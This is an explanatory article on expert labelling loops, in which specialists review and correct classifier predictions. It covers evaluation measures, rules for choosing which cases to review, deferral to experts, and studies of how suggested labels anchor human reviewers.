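# Expert review and assisted labelling: the feedback loop between specialists and classifiers

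## What an expert labelling loop is

An expert labelling loop is a way of building and maintaining a classifier, a model that assigns each case to one of a set of categories. The classifier predicts a label for every new case. Specialists trained to label such cases review some of the predictions, correct the wrong ones and settle the unclear ones. Engineers then retrain the classifier on the reviewed labels, and the cycle repeats. In its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contrasts having a "human in the loop", where people keep intervening, with ordinary supervised learning, where people mostly supply labels at the start and the algorithm then trains on its own.

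A labelling loop is also a feedback loop by the definition in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, because a model's predictions influence the data that later trains the same model. The specialist reviews those predictions before they become training data. The loop's value depends on whether the specialist's judgement still affects the labels or only confirms what the model proposed.

### Labels, scores and reference labels

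A label is the answer attached to a case, such as "disease" or "no disease" for a scan, or a species name for a photograph. Training data are cases that already have labels. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its predictions match those labels as closely as possible, so the classifier fits wrong labels as readily as right ones.

Most classifiers produce a confidence score along with the label, often a number between 0 and 1. The score needed for the system to report "disease" is called the threshold, and Google stresses that a human chooses it and that it isn't learned in training. In Google's example, a patient scores 0.95 in two successive years, but the threshold is raised from 0.94 to 0.97 in between, so the system labels the patient sick the first year and healthy the second.

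A classifier's scores are useful to a reviewer only if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, of 100 patients given a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 should turn out to have it. Calibration is measured over groups of cases, so a well-calibrated classifier can still be badly wrong about an individual patient.

A reference label is the label that engineers treat as correct when they train a classifier or score its predictions. The FDA describes a reference standard as the "best available method" for establishing the true state of a thing, which doesn't guarantee that the result is true. For a tumour, the best method may be a biopsy. For many other cases it is a specialist's opinion, so a specialist who checks the classifier is comparing its predictions with a standard that specialists set.

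Reference labels can stay wrong for years. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has been the standard test of image classifiers since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" showed a sidewinder, a different desert snake that looks nearly identical to non-experts. The team identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Untrained labellers would probably have agreed on the wrong species.

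### A worked example: 1,000 scans

An invented example illustrates the usual measures. A hospital has 1,000 scans, and 200 of them show a disease. Its classifier flags 260 scans, of which 180 show the disease and 80 are false alarms. The classifier misses the other 20 diseased scans.

| | Disease (reference label) | No disease (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the scan | 180 | 80 | 260 |
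| Classifier does not flag it | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Three ratios describe this performance, each with a different denominator:

- Precision is the share of flagged scans that really show disease: 180 / 260, or 69%.
- Recall is the share of diseased scans that the classifier flags: 180 / 200, or 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of healthy scans that it flags by mistake: 80 / 800, or 10%.

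The 10% error rate among healthy scans and the 69% precision both reflect the same 80 false alarms. Healthy scans outnumber diseased ones four to one, so even a low error rate among them makes almost a third of the flagged scans false alarms.

Accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. It is a poor measure when one category is rare. A classifier that flagged nothing would still be 80% accurate here. Google gives the more extreme example of a city with 25 days of snow in a century, where a model that always predicts "no snow" is 99.93% accurate but useless.

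All of these figures assume that the reference labels are right. Where the reference is a specialist's opinion, it helps to know how far two specialists would agree, and raw agreement flatters them, because two people who call most scans healthy will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the agreement observed, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

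Suppose two radiologists read 100 of the scans without seeing each other's answers. Both find disease in 15 scans and both find none in 75, so p_o is 0.90. In the other 10, each radiologist finds disease in five that the other calls healthy. Each therefore calls 20 scans diseased and 80 healthy, and chance would produce agreement of 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

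Kappa depends on how common the disease is, so values from hospitals with different rates of disease are hard to compare. If each reader had judged half the scans to be diseased, with the same 90 agreements, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. The published bands for "moderate" and "substantial" values are based on opinion. Kappa also measures agreement rather than correctness, so two radiologists who make the same mistakes can still score perfectly. Finally, the chance term is valid only if the two readers judged independently, which they did not if both had already seen the same suggestion from the classifier.

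### One case through the loop

*Why Do We Need Domain-Experts for End-to-End Text Classification?* (Andersen, 2023) separates a starting phase, in which people label a first batch to train the initial model, from an incremental phase, in which they keep supplying labels to refine it. In the starting phase there is no classifier to suggest labels, so specialists give blind labels, which are labels chosen without seeing a model's answer. Once the classifier exists, most loops move to assisted labelling, where the reviewer sees the suggested label before deciding.

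Take scan 412 from the invented hospital, which shows a faint shadow on one lung.

*Prediction.* The classifier gives the scan a score of 0.58. The threshold is 0.50, so the suggested label is "disease".

*Selection.* The hospital's radiologists cannot reread every scan, so a rule decides which ones they see. The rule sends them scans with scores close to the threshold, such as scan 412. A scan with a score of 0.03 keeps its label without review.

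During review, a radiologist opens the scan, sees the suggested label "disease" and judges the shadow to be an old scar. She changes the label to "no disease", which is called an override. She could also have accepted the label or marked the scan as unclear. In every case she sees the suggestion before she decides, and this can bias her judgement towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

A second radiologist reads the same scan and agrees with the classifier's label. The hospital now needs adjudication, a procedure for settling the dispute. A senior colleague finds a scan of the same patient from two years earlier, with the same shadow at the same size, and decides the shadow is a scar. "No disease" becomes the reference label. If the case exposes a gap in the codebook, the document that defines when each label applies, somebody may also add a rule about stable shadows.

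*Retraining.* Engineers add scan 412 to the training data with its new label and train the next version of the classifier. With enough such cases, the classifier should give similar shadows lower scores. If the senior colleague had been wrong, the mistake would also have entered the training data, where errors can grow from one version to the next.

*Audit.* Finally, the hospital draws some scans at random, regardless of their scores, and has specialists label them blind. This audit sample is the only part of the process that can expose a confident mistake, such as a score of 0.03 for a diseased scan. It has to stay out of the training data because, as the FDA says of test data in general, the cases used to measure a model should be independent of those used to train it.

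### The review screen

A specialist's contribution depends a good deal on what the software shows and which buttons it offers. *GAZE* (Krishna, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes one review screen in unusual detail. It belongs to a system, also called GAZE, from the data company Centific that prepares long video recordings as training material for other models. Classifiers mark stretches of video that contain personal information, possible minors, nudity, high motion or nothing at all, and a person then checks the marks. A radiologist's screen needs much the same parts, although the task is very different.

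The screen takes reviewers to each flagged item in order of priority, so they do not watch the whole recording. It shows the item's start and end times, the type of flag, the confidence score and the supporting evidence, such as still frames, a transcript passage or a sound clip. Reviewers can accept the suggested action (blurring a face, say), change when or where it applies, or override it. They can also send an ambiguous item to a queue for a second opinion. They can undo any edit, and a preview shows its effect immediately.

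Each action leaves a record with the time, the reviewer's identity, the state of the item before and after, and a code for the reason. Without the "before" state, nobody could later tell an override from an acceptance or count how often reviewers changed an item. GAZE also sends a fixed fraction of the accepted items to blind re-review, and disagreements lead to adjudication and small changes to the thresholds.

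Krishna and colleagues intend the re-review to estimate both precision and recall. As they describe it, it can estimate only precision, because a sample of accepted flags contains none of the events that the classifiers failed to flag. The lack of a recall estimate matters because, by their account, the system cuts the volume of human review by more than 80%, largely by skipping footage it rates as uninteresting. GAZE is also not a full labelling loop, since the reviewers' decisions move thresholds but do not retrain the classifiers. Krishna and colleagues list learning from overrides as future work. The time savings are also uncertain. The figures for an hour of video vary between 16 and 19 minutes, and for 15-minute clips one passage gives a saving of about a third while another gives roughly zero.

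*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) presents a cell-labelling screen that shows the reviewer every cell in the batch, since a cell's neighbours help to identify it, but marks only a random sample for review. Clicking on a marked cell brings up its default label, its current label and a set of candidate labels. Where the system is too uncertain to label an unreviewed cell, it leaves the cell unlabelled and shows the candidates, which is called deferral. With the inspection tool in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), factory inspectors accept, reject or adjust each suspected defect and then confirm the verdict on the whole image separately, so they can agree with an outline without having to fail the part.

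A reviewer's answer of "wrong" can also be too coarse. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a screen for checking links between phrases in biomedical text and entries in a reference vocabulary. Annotators distinguish links to an overly general concept from links to the wrong concept, which need different repairs. The software also records how long each decision took in order to estimate costs, though the same timings would show when a reviewer accepts a difficult case in two seconds.

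### From active learning to drafted labels

Expert labelling loops began as a way to reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, set out a cycle that is still recognisable. The classifier is applied to the unlabelled examples, a "teacher" labels those it is least certain about, and the classifier is retrained before the cycle repeats. They wanted a method that worked for rare categories. If one text in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 500 will usually contain no example of it. On newswire headlines their method needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random sampling for the same quality. Researchers call this family of methods active learning. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, explains that it is useful because expert labels are hard to obtain. Marking genes and diseases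 in text often takes biologists with doctorates, and labelling the individual sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. Active learning treats the person as an "oracle" who answers the algorithm's queries, while interactive machine learning gives the person a larger role. *Interactive machine learning: letting users build classifiers* (2001) objected to a procedure in which the domain expert prepares the data and an automatic process does the rest. Fails and Olsen (2003), in a paper also called *Interactive Machine Learning*, let users train an image classifier, look at its output and correct it through Crayons, a tool that worked like a painting program. Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), in *Power to the People*, still found that domain experts had little part in developing the models meant for them. Language models can now draft labels before anyone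 has trained a classifier for the task. In *Goldsmith* (2026) one model drafts the annotations and a second scores them. The scores are used only to decide which drafts people should check first, and the corrected drafts then serve as examples when the model annotates further items.

The earliest and latest experiments in this history did not use specialists. Lewis and Gale looked up each requested label in the existing data, and the benchmark runs in *Goldsmith* replaced the reviewer with stored correct answers. This is a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but real reviewers can tire and drift towards the suggestion on the screen, so these results show only how well a loop can work with perfect reviewers.

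### What "meaningful expertise" can mean

The demand that expertise stay meaningful in a labelling loop can mean several things, and a loop may meet one without the others.

An expert labelling loop can mean that the specialist's judgement changes the results. In the invented hospital, a radiologist who reviews all 260 flagged scans and makes no mistakes removes the 80 false alarms, which raises precision from 69% to 100%. Recall stays at 90% because she never sees the 20 missed scans. A colleague who accepts every flag completes the same number of reviews but changes nothing. Volkov and colleagues report a real case from their earlier work on ImageNet. They showed trained annotators difficult images on which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, disagreed with the annotators' labels. In about half the cases the annotators accepted the model's answer or merged it into their own, and in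 the other half they kept their label. Human judgement clearly affected the outcome, although the annotators seem to have been judging disputes over their own labels.

Expert labelling can also mean that specialists set the standard by deciding what counts as disease and how to classify borderline cases. The ImageNet team revised class definitions throughout the work and dropped its original rule of labelling every visible object, because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Yet its seven annotators were not experts in the fields they labelled, and they relied on online resources for wildlife. The people who set the standard can therefore be different from the people who know the subject. For example, a radiologist may overrule a classifier every day using definitions that a software company wrote.

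Finally, it can mean that specialists keep the skill, so that they could still read the scan if the classifier were switched off. Keeping the skill is separate from having influence or authority. A senior doctor who writes the codebook but no longer reads scans sets the standard for everyone while losing practice. If a trainee labels every scan blind as an exercise and nobody uses the answers, the trainee gains skill without affecting the results.

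## Choosing the cases a specialist reviews

The rule for choosing which cases a specialist reviews determines which of the classifier's mistakes she can correct. Scan 412 reached a radiologist because its score of 0.58 was close to the threshold. Another rule might have left it out of the queue or selected it for a different reason. A team can choose cases to improve the next version of the classifier or to get today's labels right, and the best cases for one purpose are not always the best for the other.

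### Uncertainty sampling

Lewis and Gale's rule, known as uncertainty sampling, sends out the cases the classifier is least sure about. It is still the most common rule in active learning and works with any classifier that produces probabilities. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) attributes its popularity to simplicity and efficiency. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed 144 people who work on language processing. Uncertainty sampling was the dominant strategy in the 33 recent projects with human annotators that respondents reported.

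"Least sure" has three usual definitions. Write p₁ for the probability of the classifier's favourite label and p₂ for that of the runner-up:

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, and the highest value goes to the specialist first.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, and the smallest value goes first.
- Entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, summed over all the labels, and the highest value goes first.

Suppose the invented hospital's classifier has to choose between three explanations for a shadow on the lung.

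| Scan | Scar | Infection | Tumour | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 1.41 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 |

Least confidence ranks the scans B, A, C. Margin ranks them A, B, C, because the classifier can barely separate scar from infection on scan A. Entropy ranks them C, B, A, because on scan C the classifier's doubt is spread over all three labels. None of these formulas accounts for the consequences of a mistake. A hospital that fears missed tumours above all would want a radiologist to see scan C, which least confidence and margin both rank last.

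With only two labels, the formulas always agree because each depends only on how far the score is from 0.5. However, the least certain case may not be the one closest to the decision threshold. If the hospital lowered its threshold to 0.20 to catch more disease, a scan scoring 0.22 would be just above the threshold even though the classifier was fairly confident that it showed no disease.

### Disagreement and diversity

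When a classifier's scores are badly calibrated, they are a poor guide to which cases a specialist should review. Query by committee uses votes from several models instead. Engineers train the models on the same labels and send the specialist the cases on which the votes split most evenly. With five models, the specialist reviews 3–2 splits before 4–1 splits and does not review unanimous cases.

Models can agree on a wrong label. *Curating Merchant-Matching Training Data with Two Confidence-Gated Local LLM Judges* (2026) describes a system that keeps a label for training only when two language models agree and both are confident enough. The labels it kept included 5 wrong "match" labels and 46 wrong "no match" labels. On their own, the two models let through 88 and 69 wrong "no match" labels, but they also kept more examples, so the comparison does not show how much requiring agreement helped.

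The votes can also come from people. For *VisJudge-Bench*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three crowd workers score each of 3,090 charts and dashboards from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as readability and colour. When the standard deviation of an item's scores exceeded 1.0, software flagged the item and proposed repairs, such as dropping one rating far from the other two. Three experts then worked through a queue, starting with the items whose scores diverged most.

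The experts reviewed all 3,090 items, so the ordering affected only when they saw each one. Nearly 73% of the items kept all their original ratings. Stopping halfway would have saved a lot of expert time, but the number of corrections missed would have depended on where they fell in the queue, which the overall percentages don't show. An item on which three crowd workers had made the same mistake would have been near the end of the queue.

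Selecting cases by uncertainty or disagreement can fill a batch with near-copies. If the classifier is uncertain about one kind of old scar, the 50 most uncertain scans may all show it, and the radiologist learns little after the first ten. Diversity sampling selects a more varied batch. One form, core-set selection, picks cases so that every unlabelled case lies near a chosen one in the classifier's internal representation. Other methods combine variety with a measure of usefulness. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes one that has mathematical guarantees. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024) grouped similar ads, had a language model review one ad per group and copied its decision to the rest. This greatly reduces the number of reviews, but a mistake about the representative ad spreads to the whole group.

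### Reading from the top of the ranking

Lawyers often need to find relevant documents more than they need a classifier. A company in litigation may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection of a million, perhaps one in 300. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compares three ways of choosing what the reviewer reads. In "continuous active learning", she always reads the documents with the highest scores, and every batch of decisions retrains the classifier. In "simple active learning", uncertainty sampling chooses the training documents, and once training stops, she reads down the final ranking. "Simple passive learning" differs only in choosing the training documents at random.

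Four of the eight test tasks came from a 2009 research evaluation and four from real legal matters. The collections held between about 290,000 and 1.1 million documents. A program simulated the reviewer by returning decisions based on earlier reviews, including their mistakes. Cormack and Grossman counted how many documents the program had to review, including those used for training, to find 75% of the relevant ones. The table gives the results in thousands of documents.

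| Task | Share relevant | Highest score first | Uncertainty, best stopping point | Uncertainty, stopped at 2,000 | Random, best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
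| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 37 |

Choosing documents at random required more reading than uncertainty sampling or top-ranked review on every task, even when training stopped at the ideal moment. Uncertainty sampling nearly matched top-ranked review when it also stopped at the ideal moment, but in a real case nobody knows when that is. Stopping too early greatly increased the reading, from 7,000 documents to 237,000 on task 201.

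The measure favours top-ranked review because the top-ranked documents are the ones the reviewer is looking for. Cormack and Grossman observed informally that uncertainty sampling did better when training ended well before the review. A hospital that wants a good classifier for next year's scans is closer to that situation than to document review for a lawsuit.

Their results also give reason to doubt that a random training set is safer because it is representative. On task 203, a random training set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, and top-ranked review then needed 637,000 documents instead of 6,000. Cormack and Grossman also give the example of a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1% of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails and quite possibly no relevant spreadsheets, so the classifier might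 well learn to treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant.

A follow-up, *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015), removed the settings that had to be tuned for each topic, so that a review could start from a short query or a single relevant document. *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review* (Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest, 2017) looked back at a 2016 evaluation that scored methods by the level at which precision and recall are equal. A fully automatic method scored 0.71, while two teams that let people help choose the documents scored 0.67 and 0.51. The reviewer was again simulated. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2024) describes Irish litigation in which people did the reviewing, but both tools compared there used continuous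 active learning, so the case is not a new test of that method against random choice.

### Learning to defer

None of these rules depends on whether the specialist would do any better than the classifier. Learning to defer adds that comparison. The system hands case x to the specialist when

E_model(x) > E_specialist(x) + c

where E_model is the expected loss if the classifier labels the case, E_specialist is the expected loss if the specialist does, and c is the cost of her time in the same units. If every mistake costs 1, the expected loss is simply the chance of being wrong.

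Scan 412 has a score of 0.58 for disease, so a well-calibrated classifier has a 0.42 chance of being wrong about it. Suppose radiologists misjudge 15% of such scans and each reading carries a penalty of 0.05. The deferral rule sends the scan to a radiologist because 0.42 is more than 0.20, the sum of the radiologists' error rate and the penalty. Another scan scores 0.50 but is so blurred that radiologists get 48% of similar scans wrong. Uncertainty sampling would put it first in the queue, but the deferral rule leaves it with the classifier because 0.50 is less than 0.53, the corresponding sum. The sensible step is probably to take a new scan.

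Whether a specialist should review a case depends on how bad each possible error is as well as how likely it is. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and the radiologist's time as a loss of 0.05. A scan with a score of 0.03 has a 3% chance of being wrongly labelled "no disease". If a missed disease also counts as 1, the label's expected loss is 0.03, which is less than the loss from even a perfect radiologist's time. If a missed disease counts as 20, the label's expected loss is 0.03 × 20, or 0.60. A radiologist who misses 10% of diseased scans and raises false alarms on 5% of healthy ones has an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.10 × 20 + 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.11. Including her time brings this to 0.16, which is still below 0.60, so she should review the scan.

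Engineers can learn the rule from past cases that have both a reference label and the specialist's own unaided answer. They can also train it jointly with the classifier, which then doesn't have to be as accurate on the cases it will hand over. Estimating the specialist's error is the hard part, because a single radiologist sees few examples of any rare condition, and her error rate may change when she is tired or has already seen a suggestion. The estimate of the classifier's error depends on calibration. If the classifier gives a diseased scan a score of 0.001, the computed loss is only 0.02 even with misses weighted 20 to 1, and the rule doesn't send the scan to the specialist.

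### Google's few hundred expert labels

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a method from Google's advertising business for choosing pairs of ads for experts to review. To find clickbait, for example, a language model first labels a large collection of ads as clickbait or benign, based on a written description. Software then clusters the ads in each group separately. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the software finds the ads that are closest together but have opposite labels, and experts judge them. If there are too many pairs for the budget, experts first review those that cover more of the search space.

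Two mattress ads might both promise a "secret" to better sleep, with one labelled clickbait and the other benign. Either the model has one of them wrong, or the small difference between them determines how the policy applies. An expert's answer is useful in both cases. The method can also catch a mistake the model made confidently, provided a similar ad has the opposite label.

About half of the expert labels, chosen at random, are used to train the next version of the model, and the rest are used to test it. Krause and Chang compared this procedure with training on about 100,000 crowd-sourced labels. They used two models, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on an easier and a harder task. The results are kappa values for agreement with experts.

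| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1.8 billion, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| 3.25 billion, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 3.25 billion, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55–65%, as advertised. The smaller one gained almost nothing, though it did as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. The training data shrank by a factor of 250 to 400, less than the 10,000 in the title. About 400 examples replaced 100,000 on the easier task, and about 250 did on the harder one. The factor of 10,000 refers to larger production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no results.

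It is also hard to say how much of the gain came from the selection. The crowd's labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41, so the two groups of models differed in label quality as well as in the choice of cases. The share of positive examples also rose, from about 5% to about 40%. The experiment had no third group trained on expert labels for a few hundred randomly chosen ads, which would have separated these effects. The test cases came from the same selection, so the kappa values measure performance on confusable ads, not on live traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait.

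### Whether selection still beats random choice

Researchers developed active learning with classifiers trained from scratch. A pretrained model has learned a lot about language or images before it receives any labels, so choosing examples carefully adds less.

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared four rules for choosing which comments to label and found that none had a reliable advantage over random choice. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. A language model first cut 277,902 comments to 25,974 about immigration, and crowd workers labelled 5,000 of those. The researchers then simulated the loop with stored labels, starting each run from 30 labelled comments and adding 50 in each of ten rounds. Two of the rules were based on uncertainty and two favoured variety. The researchers tried them with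 human labels and with language-model labels, on four pretrained classifiers with ten random starts each.

Hakimi and colleagues limit that conclusion to their filtered pool. Roughly a fifth of the comments in their human-labelled test set were hostile, so a random draw of 500 from a similar pool would contain about 100 hostile comments. In the legal collections, where as few as 0.25% of documents were relevant, the same draw would contain one or two relevant documents. Lewis and Gale wanted uncertainty sampling to find examples of a rare category, and the filter had already done much of that.

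Cheap labels further weaken the case for selection. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 labelled the whole filtered pool for $28, while 3,800 crowd labels cost $316, and classifiers trained on the model's labels did better than those trained on the crowd's. This held only when the model was given the same two questions as the crowd workers, first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and then whether it portrayed the group negatively. Hakimi and colleagues still used human labels for the evaluation. An independent expert relabelled 120 test comments blind and agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them.

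*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of training, in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two answers is better. For models of up to 7 billion parameters, choosing the pairs by uncertainty brought little or no gain over choosing them at random, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help one fragile 2-billion-parameter model. In one setting, that model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs, because some runs collapsed, but hardly changed with pairs chosen by uncertainty.

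Other recent results favour selection. In *From Human Annotation to Automation* (2025), a study of Arabic sentiment, active learning needed only a fraction of the labels to match the accuracy of training on fully labelled datasets. On one dataset, it reached 0.83 accuracy after 700 examples with human labels and 0.75 after 550 with language-model labels. *Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (2025) found that random choice did worse on software-engineering problems, and got most of the benefit from fewer than 30 labels. However, the task was to find the best configuration in a large table, which is closer to the lawyers' search than to training a classifier.

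Practitioners are more positive about active learning than the latest experiments are. In the survey by Romberg and colleagues, respondents for 28 of the 33 projects would use it again. The survey team had emailed 601 people who had published on the subject, so enthusiasts may be over-represented. On this evidence, selecting cases is worth the effort when the category is rare and nobody has filtered the pool. With a pretrained model and a reasonably balanced pool, a random sample is the baseline that a selection method needs to outperform.

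### What a selected queue leaves out

Suppose radiologists at the invented hospital review the 100 scans nearest the threshold and find 40 false alarms among the classifier's 100 mistakes. The 20 missed cases of disease all have scores below 0.10, so the radiologists don't review them, and the classifier is retrained with those scans labelled "no disease".

A filter placed ahead of the queue has the same effect. Hakimi and colleagues checked theirs by having GPT-5.2 relabel 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none about immigration. This is reassuring, but the true rate could still be about 0.6%, or about 1,500 of the roughly 252,000 excluded comments. The checker was also another language model, and they say a human check would be stronger.

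The reviewed cases are also unrepresentative of the rest. In the hospital example, the classifier is right on 60% of the reviewed scans and 93% of the others, so a manager who judged it by its override rate would think it far worse than it is. Training on such cases also distorts the classifier's scores. About 40% of the ads Google selected were positive. If a classifier learned its probabilities from that mix, a score of 0.50 would correspond to a real probability of about 1.5% in traffic where 1% of ads are clickbait. This figure is rough because it assumes that the selected ads are otherwise typical of their category, although they were chosen for being confusable.

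Weighting can correct for uneven selection if every case had a known chance of review. A reviewed case that had a one-in-ten chance counts as ten cases. Cormack and Grossman used these weights to estimate recall. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses uneven sampling to measure a model's performance, with a second model guiding the choice of which cases to label. This method needed about 23% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same precision.

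Strict uncertainty sampling never selects confident predictions for review, so weighting the reviewed cases cannot correct for their absence. One remedy is to reserve part of the review budget for randomly chosen cases. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a rule that selects texts in proportion to their predicted error and mixes in 10% uniform sampling. The stated reason for the uniform sampling is stability, but it also gives every text some chance of review, as a random audit does.

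*Constructing a Regional Slang Lexicon for Electricity Demands via Soft-Label Bidirectional Anchoring* (2026) planned a similar mixture of up to 100 borderline and random terms, to be checked by an expert in the Yuxi dialect of Chinese and in power-company customer service. Only 46 terms were available, 13 of them borderline, so the expert reviewed them all. The expert and the model agreed well on whether a term concerned electricity, with a kappa of 0.85. Both also labelled all 46 terms as dialect, which the paper reports as a kappa of 1.0. Kappa is undefined in this case, because expected chance agreement is also 100% when only one answer occurs, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

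Reviewers are the least studied part of case selection. Respondents to Romberg and colleagues' survey named hard cases as their main obstacle in active learning, and a good selection rule sends them mostly hard cases. Labels for these cases are also less reliable. In the TikTok study, pairs of annotators agreed on 56–69% of comments on contested topics and on over 90% of comments on clear-cut ones. Simulations with stored labels cannot measure how quickly a queue of hard cases tires a specialist.

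The mix of cases in a queue also affects what the reviewer expects to see. If 40% of the ads in her queue are clickbait, she may begin to find it in ads that she would have passed in ordinary traffic. Cormack and Grossman accept that the share of relevant documents and the order of reading influence real reviewers, but they guessed that a queue with many relevant documents would help, since lawyers would learn early what a relevant document looks like. They left that guess for others to test. Adding some clear-cut cases would keep the reviewer familiar with the ordinary mix, but it would mean paying a specialist to confirm labels that the classifier already had right.

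## Showing the specialist the model's suggested label

Labelling software can show a radiologist the model's suggested label, such as "disease", as soon as she opens a scan, and let her override it. It could instead ask for her own reading first, or offer her several findings to choose from. These designs differ in when the suggestion appears and which answer takes the least effort.

| Form of help | When the suggestion appears | To agree | To disagree |
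|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | After the specialist marks something | Pick an item | Search for another label |
| Pre-filled label | Before she has judged the case | Click once | Change or delete the label |
| Confidence flag | Together with the label | As for the label | As for the label |
| Delayed suggestion | After she has recorded her own label | Change her answer, if it differs | Keep her answer |

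A pre-filled label makes it easy for the specialist to agree with the model. Delaying the suggestion makes it easy for her to keep her own judgement, but anchoring is possible either way.

### Ranked lists

In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) tested ranked lists and pre-filled labels on the same 18 clinicians. Four had finished medical school and 14 were in their third or fourth year, so they had clinical training but little of a specialist's experience. The clinicians had to find every medical concept in a set of hospital notes and link it to one of more than 400,000 entries in a standard vocabulary. The work needs medical knowledge because doctors' shorthand is ambiguous. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis, mental status or medical student.

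In stage 1, each clinician highlighted a phrase and then chose its label. Five had only a search box. Six also saw a list of ten recommended labels, and seven saw a weakened list, from which the researchers had removed the correct label for a quarter of the phrases that did not match a vocabulary entry word for word. The correct label was on the standard list 83% of the time and on the weakened list 73%. The clinicians practised with their own version first, so they could learn where it failed.

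Both lists cut the median time per label from 6 seconds to 3. The median clinician with the standard list found and correctly labelled 80% of the reference annotations, against 76% in each of the other groups. The gap between the standard list and no list could have been chance. Levy and colleagues also counted how often clinicians went beyond the list and searched:

| Phrases | Searched, standard list | Searched, weakened list |
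|---|---|---|
| Correct label on both lists | 17% | 17% |
| Correct label on neither list | 85% | 82% |
| Correct label removed from the weakened list only | 15% | 73% |

The clinicians were good at judging when the list would not contain the right label. When the algorithm could not label a phrase correctly, they usually searched, and their recall was about the same as that of clinicians with no list. When they expected the algorithm to suggest the right label but the researchers had removed it, their recall was 53%, compared with 76% in the other groups. Some clinicians chose "ultrasonography" for "echo" when a search would have found "echocardiogram", and others recorded that no label existed.

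Fewer searches could explain most of the loss in recall. If the clinicians who searched did as well as the other groups, and those who didn't search always got the label wrong, recall would be 0.73 × 0.76, or about 55%. A retrained classifier that makes new kinds of errors might mislead reviewers in the same way, because they would still be expecting the old ones.

### Pre-filled labels

In stage 2 the same clinicians labelled three more notes, but for most of the clinicians the software had already highlighted and labelled many phrases. Three clinicians had no pre-filled labels, four had the standard set, five had the standard set with confidence flags, and five had the standard set plus some wrongly highlighted phrases. The paper's group sizes add up to 17, although it reports 18 participants. The standard set covered 76% of the reference annotations, and 85% of its labels were right.

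Pre-filling prevented some omissions. Clinicians accepted more than 99% of the correct suggestions, while without suggestions the median clinician found and correctly labelled only 86% of the same concepts. When the suggested label was wrong, the median clinician accepted it unchanged 17% of the time. For a patient with a persistent cough, ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence", which the vocabulary defines as mental perseverance, although they could have clicked a button to see the definition. One clinician accepted 8% of the wrong labels and another accepted 58%, and their accuracy in stage 1 did not predict this difference.

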